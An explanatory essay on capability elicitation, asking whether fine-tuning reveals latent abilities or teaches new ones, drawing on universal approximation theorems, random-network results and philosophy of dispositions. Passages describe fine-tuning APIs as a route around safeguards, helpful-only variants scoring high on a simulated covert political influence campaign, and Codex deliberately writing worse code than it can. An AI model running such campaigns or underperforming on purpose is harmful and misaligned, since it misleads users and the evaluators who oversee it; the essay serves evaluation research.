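# Does fine-tuning show that a model already had a capability? The trivialization objection and the proposed cutoffs

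## Why evaluators fine-tune a model before saying what it cannot do

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model. Companies use it to turn a general model into a product. Evaluators, who test models for useful or dangerous abilities, use it to find out what a model can do at its best. They train the model a little more, test it, and count whatever abilities appear as ones it already had. That inference can fail, because training can also give a model abilities it did not have before.

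A company may withhold a harmless model if evaluators credit the model with a capability that their own fine-tuning taught it. But if evaluators are too strict about what counts as a capability, they declare a model safe even though an outsider could make it dangerous with a few hundred examples.

### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start out random, and a randomly initialized network produces gibberish. In pretraining, a program runs the network on an enormous body of text, today usually trillions of tokens. The program compares the network's predictions with the tokens that actually follow and adjusts the weights slightly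 to make those tokens more probable. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text.

Fine-tuning starts from those weights instead of random ones. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with good answers and otherwise uses the same procedure as pretraining, which raises the probability of the right next token. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the trainer to supply good answers. The model produces its own attempts, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

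Both methods can change every weight or only some. A common way to use fewer computing resources is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay frozen. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for it needs two matrices with 4,096 × 8 entries each, or 65,536 weights in total, which is 0.4% of the original number.

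Nothing in these procedures records whether an update has uncovered an ability or created one. The arithmetic is the same.

### Why ordinary outputs can understate a model

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a capability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. A latent capability is one that the model has but doesn't show in its ordinary outputs. This is a problem for evaluators because, before fine-tuning, a model with a latent capability can get the same score as a model that lacks the capability. A model that scores zero out of 100 on a chemistry test may know no chemistry, or it may know chemistry that its answers don't show.

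A base model is often hard to test because it continues text instead of following instructions. Given a quiz question, it may add five more, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured a subtler form of this problem in Codex, a model that OpenAI made by fine-tuning its GPT models on public code. They put three solved programming exercises in front of a new one. When the three solutions contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code for the new exercise than after correct solutions, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code anyway helped only a little. A tester who saw only the outputs from buggy prompts would have underrated Codex, especially the largest version.

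Even the number of attempts affects a model's score. Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem, where one success was enough.

Developers train most of the models they release to refuse harmful requests. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a report on research from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programs, points out that these models often refuse the questions that test for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity or biosecurity. A refusal scores zero on a capability test, but evaluators learn almost nothing from that score about what the model knows. Developers therefore also train "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, even harmful ones.

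Answer format can also ruin a model's score. If the grading script accepts only a single letter, a model that writes a paragraph of sound reasoning fails. Fine-tuning on a few examples may fix this, and the score then jumps even though the model has learned only how to format its answer. Donoway and colleagues treat such format learning as an early effect of fine-tuning, distinct from acquiring a capability.

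Better prompts solve some of these problems. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the tendency that gets in the way, and evaluators also have to account for other people fine-tuning the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing models before safeguards are added, to estimate the harm an adversary with unrestricted access could do. Its list of ways around safeguards includes fine-tuning APIs, which let customers train a company's model on their own data. It also concedes that full elicitation is uncertain, so these tests only approximate the worst case.

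That concession matters most for negative findings. One successful run is enough to show that a model can do something, but a failed run may only mean that the evaluator did not try the right thing. Failure on a few prompts is weak evidence that a model cannot do something when a modest amount of training might overturn that conclusion. Donoway and colleagues explain that this matters for safety because an actor with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with very little data and compute, whereas having to teach the model a new capability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

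### A case from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows how much a test result can depend on which version of a model is tested. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) One test measures whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. The model works in a simulation of several social media platforms, where it has tools for opening accounts, posting and tracking the results, but faces account bans and rate limits. Its task is to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reported the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

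The finished model refused both tasks. Its helpful-only variant scored 29.5 and 28.5.

The finished versions of the earlier models in the comparison also refused. If Anthropic had tested only finished versions, every model would have had a similarly low score. The helpful-only variants' scores differed widely. On the turnout scenario, the Claude Sonnet 5 variant scored 18.5, 11 points below the Mythos 5.1 variant.

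Anthropic uses the helpful-only variant to assess what it calls "the raw capability of the model". This variant is one of several versions that exist during training, and it has had less harmlessness training, so its weights differ from those of the released model. Anthropic nevertheless attributes the variant's score to the model itself. That attribution is easy to accept here, because leaving out refusal training is unlikely to teach a network to manage fake accounts. It would be much harder to accept if the variant had first been trained on a thousand successful campaigns.

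Anthropic still called the overall result inconclusive. Its threshold concerns models that can run deceptive operations from end to end with less than 10% human oversight. The test used simulated users instead of people, and the scores were near the maximum. Three weeks later, Anthropic ran the same kind of test for its next model, Claude Opus 5.5. That model's *System Card* (2026) reports that a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training was slightly less capable at such campaigns than Mythos 5.1.

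### What OpenAI meant by "capable" in 2021

The Codex paper contains an early attempt to define when fine-tuning reveals a capability. In an appendix on alignment, Chen and colleagues wanted to show that Codex sometimes writes worse code than it could, so they needed to distinguish this from being unable to write good code. They call a model misaligned with the user's intent if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, although it is capable of outputting A and capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Applying this definition depends largely on what counts as "capable".

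On this definition, a model is capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. One way to show this is to get the model to perform the task with a better prompt, direct changes to the network's internals (model surgery), "fine-tuning on a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training", or any other method that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". Another is to show that the model is capable of a second task that it could not solve without performing the first.

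A model that meets any one of these conditions is capable, but a model that meets none of them may still be capable, so an evaluator can't use the definition to establish that a model *cannot* do something.

The fine-tuning run is supposed to be "much smaller" than pretraining, but no number is given. If pretraining took 10 trillion tokens, some people would call a fine-tuning run of 1 trillion much smaller, yet 1 trillion tokens is enough to pretrain a respectable model from random weights. Whether a run counts as much smaller also depends on the size of the pretraining run. Codex trained on 100 billion tokens of code, which is a third of a pretraining run of 300 billion tokens but one percent of a run of 10 trillion. Training on the same code could therefore count as teaching in the first case and as elicitation in the second.

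Measuring fine-tuning by the quantity of data also leaves out what the data contains. Ten pages describing a secret procedure are a tiny dataset, but a model that can recite the procedure after fine-tuning on them learned it from those pages. It is also unclear what to count in reinforcement learning, where the trainer may supply only problems and a grader while the model writes most of the text it learns from. Finally, the definition doesn't include compute, although a trainer can run through the same thousand examples once or ten thousand times.

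The clause about harnessing latent capabilities is meant to catch such cases, but it assumes that evaluators already know which techniques harness a capability and which add one. If they knew that, they would have no need to count the data. Chen and colleagues did not claim to have settled the matter, and a footnote to their account of misalignment mentions "various problems and subtleties" without discussing them further.

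Their own argument has one of these problems. To call Codex misaligned, they had to show that it could distinguish users who want bug-free code from users who do not. They assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would make Codex detect an instruction to write correct code, and inferred that Codex already had the capability. But a small network trained from scratch can also learn to detect a fixed line of text, so the fact that Codex would learn this easily is poor evidence that it already could do it.

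Codex is an even harder case for the definition. A GPT model with 12 billion weights solved none of the HumanEval problems when given one attempt at each, and after fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of code it solved 28.8%. GPT models already had some programming ability, since GPT-3 could write simple programs from English descriptions. But Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a pretrained language model didn't improve the results and only made training converge faster. They guessed that the code dataset, 159 gigabytes of Python files, was so large that the earlier pretraining no longer affected the results. If so, the final score is very little evidence of what GPT could do before fine-tuning.

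### The question after a passed test

So a model fails a test, an evaluator fine-tunes it, and now it passes. Did the original model have the capability? "Yes, because fine-tuning worked" cannot be the whole answer: according to the trivialization objection, if unlimited fine-tuning counts as elicitation, then every sufficiently large network has every capability, including one with random weights. Somewhere there has to be a cutoff, a limit beyond which fine-tuning counts as teaching. Researchers have proposed several quantities on which to base one, and one kind of evidence that is not a quantity at all:

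- The number of training examples is the simplest, and it is the measure closest to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and mostly a style of answering afterwards.
- Fine-tuning compute can be set against pretraining compute, with both counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.
- Distance is either how far the weights move during fine-tuning (weight-space distance) or how far the outputs move on a stated set of inputs (function-space distance).
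- A from-scratch baseline is the cost of reaching the same performance from random weights, which an evaluator can compare with the cost of fine-tuning.
- Excess description length (EDL), the measure that Donoway and colleagues define, is the number of bits of generalizable information that the model takes from its fine-tuning data.
- Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and the drop in that length when the program may use the model's weights indicates how much the model contributes.
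- Circuits are the parts of a network that carry out identifiable steps of a computation, and an evaluator can look at whether the fine-tuned model relies on ones that were there before.

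## The argument that unlimited fine-tuning gives every network every capability

The simplest rule an evaluator could adopt is to credit a model with any capability that appears after fine-tuning, however much fine-tuning it took. The trivialization objection is an argument against that rule:

1. A model has a capability if some amount of fine-tuning would make it perform the task.
2. For any task, some amount of fine-tuning would make a sufficiently large randomly initialized network perform it.
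3. Therefore, for any task, a sufficiently large randomly initialized network already has the capability to perform it.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion makes the word "capability" useless for testing models. Evaluators want to separate models that can plan a cyberattack from models that can't, and they can't do that if a network with random weights counts as able to plan one. So one of the premises must be rejected, and the objection is to premise 1.

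Suppose a network has weights W₀, and some other weights W* would perform the task. Adding the change W* − W₀ to the network's weights gives W*, whatever W₀ was. If every possible change counts as elicitation, then premise 1 implies that the network already had the capability whenever W* exists. This conclusion applies to random weights as well as pretrained ones.

### Three meanings of "can be fine-tuned"

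Premise 2 is ambiguous, and its truth depends on which of these claims it makes:

- **Existence:** some setting of the weights performs the task.
- **Trainability:** gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights step by step to reduce the error, reaches such a setting from a random start.
- **Data:** somebody can supply the examples, or the grader, that the training run would need.

Some set of weights would make a network print next week's winning lottery numbers, and gradient descent would find those weights in minutes, given the right training example. But nobody can write that example before the draw. A random network can therefore predict the lottery on the existence reading but not on the data reading.

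Most of the mathematics cited in this debate is about existence.

### Theorems on what a random network can become

The oldest support for this argument comes from universal approximation theorems, which date from 1989. In a standard version, a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy, if the layer is wide enough and its activation function (the nonlinear step each neuron applies) is not a polynomial.

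The reason is easy to see with the ReLU activation, which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The combination ReLU(x − v + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − v) + ReLU(x − v − 1) is a triangular bump that has height 1 at x = v and 0 everywhere beyond v − 1 and v + 1. Adding up such bumps, scaled to the heights of a curve at regular intervals, gives a chain of straight segments that follows the curve. With points 0.1 apart, the chain stays within 0.0025 of x² between 0 and 1. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter and takes about twice as many neurons.

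In 2020, researchers proved a corresponding theorem for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. But these theorems allow every weight to change, while evaluators often train only a small part of a model. Several theorems about random networks challenge the reply that the objection might lose its force if only modest kinds of fine-tuning counted.

**Deleting weights.** Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, showed that pruning alone can be enough. Take any target ReLU network with bounded weights, and a random network twice as deep and sufficiently wide. With high probability, one can delete weights from the random network so that what remains matches the target to within a chosen error on every input of length at most 1. The surviving weights keep their random values. Researchers call such a subnetwork a strong lottery ticket.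 (In the original lottery ticket hypothesis, the subnetwork still needs training.)

The proof approximates each target weight with a two-step path through the random network. Suppose the target weight is 0.37. A path's effect is the product of its two random weights. If both are uniform between −1 and 1, about one product in a hundred falls between 0.36 and 0.38, so with a thousand paths a good match is almost certain. The construction keeps that path and deletes the others. It uses one path for positive inputs and another for negative ones because a ReLU blocks negative values.

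Sreenivasan, Rajput and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks*, point out that finding a target network inside a random one is trivial if the random network can be any size. An exponentially wide network will contain near-copies of the target's weights by chance. The theorems are interesting because they need much smaller networks. For a target 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep, with an allowed error of 0.01, the formula from Malach and colleagues gives a width of about a trillion, ignoring constants. A different proof, also from 2020, reduced this to about 14,000. Sreenivasan and colleagues then showed that the sizes of the random weights hardly matter, since every weight can be +1 or −1, apart from a scaling factor on the last layer.

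Normalization layers rescale and shift the signals inside a network, and they hold a tiny share of its weights. *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers* (Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos, 2023) proves that tuning these layers alone can also make a random network match a target network. The target is a ReLU network of width d whose weight matrices have norm at most 1. The random network is twice as deep, and every second layer has d² neurons. With probability 1, there are scales and shifts that make the two networks agree exactly on all inputs of length at most 1.

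The proof works by counting equations. One layer of the target has a d × d weight matrix, so there are d² numbers to match. Two random layers with d² neurons between them have d² adjustable scales, and each entry of their combined matrix is a weighted sum of those scales. Matching the target therefore gives d² linear equations in d² unknowns, which have a solution with probability 1 when the weights are random. Large shifts keep the inputs to the ReLUs between the layers positive, so the ReLUs pass them through unchanged. A target of width 64 requires 4,096 neurons between the two random layers.

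*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) shows that low-rank adapters (LoRA) can turn a frozen random ReLU network into an exact copy of a target network on any bounded set of inputs. If both networks have width D and the random network has M layers for every layer of the target, adapters of rank D/M and new bias terms are enough. This holds with probability 1 when both networks' weights come from continuous distributions. Each target matrix differs from the product of the M corresponding random matrices by an error matrix of rank at most D. An adapter of rank R can correct R dimensions of that error, so M adapters can correct all D if R × M is at least D.

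At width 4,096, with 32 frozen layers per target layer, the required rank is 128. A rank-8 adapter would need 512 frozen layers per target layer. For transformers, Zeng and Lee's result covers a target of the same size and needs adapters whose rank is about half the embedding size. That is not a small change, because at width 4,096 a rank-2,048 adapter holds exactly as many numbers as the matrix it modifies.

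But Zeng and Lee also proved that if the first layer of a random network stays frozen, retraining all the later layers will, with probability 1, fail to exactly reproduce even a one-layer target of the same width. The choice of which weights to train therefore matters, and the number of trainable weights is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can achieve.

### Frozen weights and an unlimited prompt

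An evaluator might respond by forbidding weight changes and counting only what a prompt can bring out. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that this doesn't avoid the problem, at least under a generous definition of a prompt that includes "soft prompts". The network in the paper has one attention layer with a single head, between an input map and an output map, and all its weights are random and untrained. For almost every draw of those weights, a suitable soft prompt makes the network approximate any given Hölder function whose inputs lie on a smooth, bounded surface such as a sphere. A Hölder function has no jumps, and its outputs at any two points x and y differ by at most L·|x − y|^α, for some constants L and α, with α between 0 and 1.

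The construction relies on attention computing weighted averages. Nadaraya–Watson regression, a classical method, predicts a function's value at a new point by averaging known values, with more weight on nearby points. Hsu and Lai make the random attention layer compute this average. Each vector in the soft prompt represents one data point, and its coordinates solve a small system of linear equations, with one equation for each coordinate of the point's position, one for an offset and one for the known value. For points on a sphere in three-dimensional space, that makes five equations, and a prompt vector in their main experiments had 256 coordinates. With random weights, the system has a solution with probability 1.

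So the prompt contains the training set. The attention layer does the averaging, but whoever wrote the prompt supplies all the information about the function. Accuracy depends on the number of prompt vectors. For a function on a sphere with α = 1, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many.

The theorem also doesn't show that a user could type something that makes a random network useful, because a soft prompt can use any real-valued vectors, while each token in a written prompt selects a vector from the model's fixed list. But it does show that banning weight changes doesn't answer the objection if prompts can be arbitrarily long and precise.

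Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, go further and mostly accept the objection's conclusion. They started with a system of 1,857 string-rewriting rules that can simulate any computer program. They trained a codebook, which translates the system's 249 symbols into inputs for a frozen, randomly initialized language model, until the model's outputs matched every rule. This worked for several architectures above a minimum size. A model that applies all the rules correctly, and appends each output to its input, can run any algorithm. They conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", the ease of finding a suitable prompt, without adding computational power.

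That position is coherent, but it won't help an evaluator. A blank laptop can run any chess program too, but it can't play chess until someone installs one. The codebook turns the random network into a general-purpose computer, and the program for each task still has to come from elsewhere.

### Random transformers that learned to add

All of these are proofs that something exists, plus a few small experiments. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested what gradient descent can do with a random network on recognizable tasks. They froze the middle layers of a transformer at their random values and trained only the embeddings: the vectors that represent each token and each position at the input, and the matrix that converts the final activations into predictions. Their two-layer networks learned four tasks:

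- Modular addition is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 199.
- Needle-in-a-haystack is finding the value that follows a given marker in a list of up to 30 marker–value pairs.
- Decimal addition is adding two 10-digit numbers digit by digit.
- Parenthesis balancing is judging whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is properly nested.

The table gives median test accuracy over ten random starts. "Random" networks have trained embeddings and frozen random middle layers.

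| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

At width 1,024 the random networks reached perfect accuracy. On parentheses they beat the fully trained transformer, a result Zhong and Andreas attribute to imperfect training settings. The modular addition run trained 203,776 weights, 0.8% of the network, and left about 25.2 million frozen. The training was still extensive. The modular addition runs went through their training set 5,000 times, presenting about 188 million examples counting repeats, and the other three tasks each used 10 million freshly generated examples.

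Zhong and Andreas take such success to imply that "the randomly initialized model can already perform the target task", up to a choice of encoding. They have good evidence that the frozen layers contribute. The networks correctly answered sums that were not in the training data, so the embeddings weren't just storing answers. They also found that the networks that solved needle-in-a-haystack had attention patterns like those in fully trained models, with each value attending to its marker and the final query to the matching value.

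But choosing the encoding can be a large part of solving the task. In the modular addition networks, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles. Addition with a remainder is rotation around a circle, so the embeddings supplied much of the structure that makes the task solvable. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the input side or only the output side, accuracy on new sums fell to about 1% or below, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

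A slide rule is a fair comparison. Two blank rulers can be used to add lengths by sliding one along the other, and engraving them with logarithmic scales makes it possible to multiply with them. It would be odd to say that the blank rulers could already multiply and only needed the right encoding, even though the scales would be useless without the sliding.

At width 1,024, the networks succeeded consistently across the ten random starts. If nearly every draw of the weights works, success reflects the architecture and its width and doesn't distinguish one set of weights from another. But an evaluator who says that a particular model already had a capability is making a claim about that model's weights.

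Zhong and Andreas found that training a random network's embeddings confines its activations largely to a small number of directions in which the random layers happen to compute something useful. Width matters because a wide network has many more such directions than a narrow one. Modular addition needs very few, and their construction for it uses only six dimensions. When they trained random transformers to imitate other small networks, the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated network went from 12 to 32.

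They also had the networks memorize an arbitrary answer for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers, a task with no pattern to exploit. At width 128, a fully trained transformer memorized 80.54% of the answers and a random one 4.53%. The random network had fewer trainable weights and also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. On simple children's stories, random transformers of width 512 wrote text that was largely grammatical but made no sense. Their prediction error was about the same as that of a fully trained network of width 32, which had less than a tenth as many trainable weights.

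### Where the second premise gives way

Premise 2 is false for a network of fixed size if "any task" is taken literally. A network with N weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16N) possible settings, which is fewer than the number of possible tables of arbitrary facts once the tables are long enough. The memorization task came close to a practical limit of this kind. Its answers amount to about 2.36 million bits, and the fully trained network stored 1.9 million of them with 659,584 weights. At the same rate per weight, storing all the answers would have required about 819,000 weights. So any task that a network could perform can be performed by a large enough network, but no single network is large enough for all such tasks.

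Training also does not always produce a capability that a network could have. Giannou and colleagues state that their theorems involve no training, and Zeng and Lee explicitly set optimization aside. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best subnetwork for every kind of data. This is a worst-case result, and search often works in practice. Sreenivasan and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which pruning alone found highly accurate image classifiers inside random networks.

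Gradient descent can still fail completely to find a working prompt that exists. In Hsu and Lai's fully random network, the soft prompts they calculated by formula performed almost exactly as the theory predicts, but gradient descent found no useful prompts for the same kind of network. They attribute this to the scale of the random weights, which makes the attention scores too large for gradient descent to work. When they fixed the input and output maps and left only the attention weights random, trained prompts did slightly better than the calculated ones.

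Reinforcement learning from a random start has a simpler problem. A network that picks uniformly among 50,000 tokens will write a particular 20-token program about once in 10^94 attempts. Even though many different programs may be correct, the network will almost never write one, so there will be almost no successes to reinforce.

These failures limit premise 2, but the objection to premise 1 still stands. If a language model acquired a capability in training, a random network with the same architecture can acquire it too. The network is large enough, because it is the same size as the trained model. Gradient descent can find the right weights, because it did so from equally random weights when the developer trained the model. The data exist, because the developer used them. If fine-tuning has no limit, that whole training run counts as fine-tuning of the random network. So on all three readings,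 the random network has every capability that a model of its kind ever learned. This version of the objection needs no theorems, and it covers nearly every capability an evaluator would want to test.

### Why a limit blocks the argument

Premise 1 could instead include a budget, so that a model has a capability if fine-tuning within some budget B makes it perform the task. To reach the same conclusion, the argument would then need a stronger premise 2, that a random network can learn any task within B. This is false for most tasks of interest and any modest B. For example, a budget of a thousand examples is far too small for the trillions of tokens in a pretraining run.

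A small experiment illustrates the difference. *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 256 English tweets to label them as positive or negative. The prompt asked only for an "evaluation", so the model had to learn the task from the examples. The fine-tuned model could then label French translations of the tweets as well. This worked with every labeling scheme tested, including one in which "Horizontal" meant positive and "Vertical" meant negative.

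The training examples contained no French, so a randomly initialized network could not have learned to read French from them. The post calls the dataset "wildly insufficient to train a model from random initialization", and a limit on fine-tuning needs to ensure that the data is insufficient in this way. The tweets taught GPT-4o-mini which labels to use, but it had already learned French, and what makes a tweet positive, in earlier training.

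Researchers have proposed several kinds of limits, including the Codex paper's condition on the amount of data and the information measure of Donoway and colleagues. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already accessible behaviors more likely from training that expands the set of behaviors a model can reach. This distinction works only if "accessible" has its own limit, since almost any behavior is accessible with unlimited attempts. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many parameters may change, and reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. Even Lewandowski and colleagues need a limit, because "ease of finding a suitable prompt" depends on how much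 effort the search takes.

The theorems still show that B must be chosen carefully, because restricting *which* part of a network may change is not the same as limiting *how much* the fine-tuner can put there. In Giannou and colleagues' construction, the number of adjustable scales and shifts is of the same order as the number of weights in the target. Zeng and Lee's adapters hold up to twice as many numbers as the target does. Hsu and Lai's prompt has a vector for every data point. In all these cases the adjustable part can hold the entire solution, and the random network around it only has to be rich enough to use it. Keeping weight changes small is not a safeguard by itself either, because very wide networks can learn while each weight barely moves (lazy training).

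A single value of B also won't suit every task, because a budget that excludes random networks on one task may let them pass another. With the same parts frozen, a random network of width 16 reached 87.3% on parenthesis balancing but 1.3% on modular addition.

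## Deciding what is claimed: being able, or being able to learn

Before choosing a budget, an evaluator has to decide what the claim is. "This model can write malware" may mean that it can do so now, or only that it could learn to. The trivialization objection shifts from the second meaning to the first. Philosophers have several ways of describing this shift, the oldest dating back more than two thousand years.

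### Students, magnets and theremins

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes two ways in which someone who isn't using any knowledge can still be a "potential knower." Any human being is a potential knower of grammar, because humans can learn it. Someone who has studied grammar is also a potential knower, but can use the knowledge at will unless something external prevents it. Philosophers often call the untaught person's condition first potentiality and the trained person's second potentiality.

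It takes instruction to go from first to second potentiality, but not to go from second potentiality to actual use. Aristotle writes that this latter step "ought not to be called teaching but something else". Evaluators now call it elicitation, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) borrows Aristotle's terms to describe what fine-tuning does.

The first premise of the trivialization argument, that any amount of fine-tuning counts, describes first potentiality (being able to learn a task) well. In this sense, the conclusion is only that every sufficiently large network could learn the task, which is harmless. The conclusion is absurd only if "has the capability" means second potentiality (already being able to do the task), and the argument gives no reason to believe the conclusion in that sense.

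The philosopher C. D. Broad ranked dispositions by order. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability" and "capability" among the many words for it. A magnet has a first-order disposition to attract iron filings. An unmagnetized iron bar has a second-order disposition to acquire that one, because it would become a magnet inside an electric coil. In Broad's terms, the error in the trivialization argument is treating a higher-order disposition as a first-order one.

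Dispositions can also have higher orders. If turning coal tar into a synthetic silk takes several chemical steps, coal tar has silk's dispositions at an order that rises with the number of steps. For neural networks, counting steps soon becomes arbitrary, because pretraining and fine-tuning both consist of many small weight updates, and nothing determines whether a run of 10,000 updates is one step or 10,000. So the order of a disposition can't serve as a cutoff.

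The philosopher Barbara Vetter uses the term "iterated potentiality" for a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality. *Potentialism and S5*, a paper on Vetter's theory, gives the example of a person who can't play the theremin, an electronic instrument, but could learn by practicing. For Vetter, an iterated potentiality is enough to make something possible, so it is possible for this person to play the theremin skillfully even though they can't play it now. The trivialization argument shows that it is possible in the same sense for a random network to perform the task, but an evaluator who reports a capability means something stronger.

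Vetter also allows joint potentialities. A key can open a particular door only because the two together have the potentiality for it. Similarly, a network and a fine-tuning dataset can be seen as jointly having the potentiality to produce a capable model, but we would still have to find out how much each contributes.

These distinctions show what is wrong with the argument, but they don't classify the cases evaluators care about. Suppose a model fails a test until somebody fine-tunes it on 200 examples. The model may have needed lessons, like the untaught person, or only the removal of an obstacle, like the grammarian. The effect of refusal training resembles an obstacle, but an internal one, stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

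### What it means for a model to "try"

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the philosophy of human abilities to language models. On their account, a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition and the distinction between competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it).

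Harding and Sharadin start from a simpler view, which they think most people in machine learning hold: a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. The conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing each next token. On this view, a capable model can still fail under bad conditions, but coincidental successes also count as capabilities. If a prompt tells the model to output 57 regardless of the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition.

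The word "tried" is meant to exclude such cases, and it doesn't require the model to have a mind. A model tries to add if adding is the best explanation of its output. One test is to change the question in ways that should affect the answer and in ways that shouldn't. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with "plus" should not. The model that was told to say 57 fails this test because it still says 57 when 24 replaces 23.

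An evaluator following Harding and Sharadin's procedure asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts to answer, and checks whether the model succeeds reliably on the rest. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough. Suppose a model refuses 900 out of 1,000 chemistry questions, attempts 100 and gets 95 right. Its raw score is 9.5%, but its success rate when it tries is 95%. They warn against relying on such a result if the model tries only on a very narrow range of questions.

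This gives a sensible result for ordinary refusal training, which mostly changes how often a model tries and leaves its success when trying about the same. But Harding and Sharadin see a problem in the case of a model that always refuses, whatever the prompt. Training seems to have removed its ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest a possible further requirement, that there be something the model is reasonably likely to do that would lead to success.

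A random network, which knows no chemistry, raises the same problem. It never tries to answer a chemistry question, so it has no failed attempts to count against it. The amendment excludes it, because nothing it is likely to write leads to correct chemistry. But the amendment also excludes the model that knows chemistry and always refuses. An evaluator who sees only their outputs can't give these two models different verdicts for the right reason, which makes fine-tuning tempting.

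### What follows when the weights change

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and its parameters, including all its weights. They count everything else as a background condition, even the prompt and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every test, and evaluators vary prompts and sometimes tokenizers.

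It follows that fine-tuning produces a second model. Harding and Sharadin accept this and call it the only principled view, because fine-tuning a model doesn't differ in kind from training a new one that starts from the old weights. On this view the trivialization argument fails, because training a random network until it can write malware gives that capability only to the trained network, which is a different model.

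The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who fine-tunes on ten examples. If the model then passes a test, the result is strictly about the fine-tuned model. Harding and Sharadin let it count as indirect evidence about the original model if the fine-tuning took very little compute compared with the original training. They also suggest that the compute needed could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

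The strength of that evidence depends on how often models without the capability would also pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some capability. Suppose also that a given fine-tuning run brings 90% of models with the capability up to the passing score, but only 5% of models without it. A pass then raises the probability from 20% to about 82%. In these terms, the trivialization objection is that with unlimited fine-tuning both pass rates approach 100%, so a pass leaves the probability at about 20%.

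Drawing the line at the weights is somewhat awkward, though. A user can attach or remove an adapter much like a prompt, and a developer can merge it permanently into the original weights without changing the outputs. A trained soft prompt changes no weights. If the weights mark the boundary, the adapter creates a new model while the soft prompt is a background condition, even though the same data and gradient descent may have produced both. Harding and Sharadin grant that the boundary is largely a matter of convention.

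Even with this boundary, a limit on prompts is still needed. Harding and Sharadin count any function that turns a question into an input as a prompting strategy, including one that works out the answer and writes it into the prompt. To exclude a model that merely repeats the answer, they rely on the test for whether a model is trying. That test handles crude cases well, but it is less clear how to classify a model that carries out a method supplied by a long prompt.

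### Answer one: no fine-tuning counts

An evaluator could take the strict view and credit the original model only with what it does under some prompt. This excludes the random network (at least with ordinary prompts of reasonable length), and nobody has to justify a numerical cutoff for fine-tuning.

A counterexample to this view is a base model that has learned the capital of Mongolia but never gives it when asked, because it doesn't follow instructions. Someone then fine-tunes it on 50 questions and answers about cooking and sport, none of which mention Mongolia, and it answers "Ulaanbaatar". It would be unreasonable to deny that the original weights stored this fact just because fine-tuning changed them slightly.

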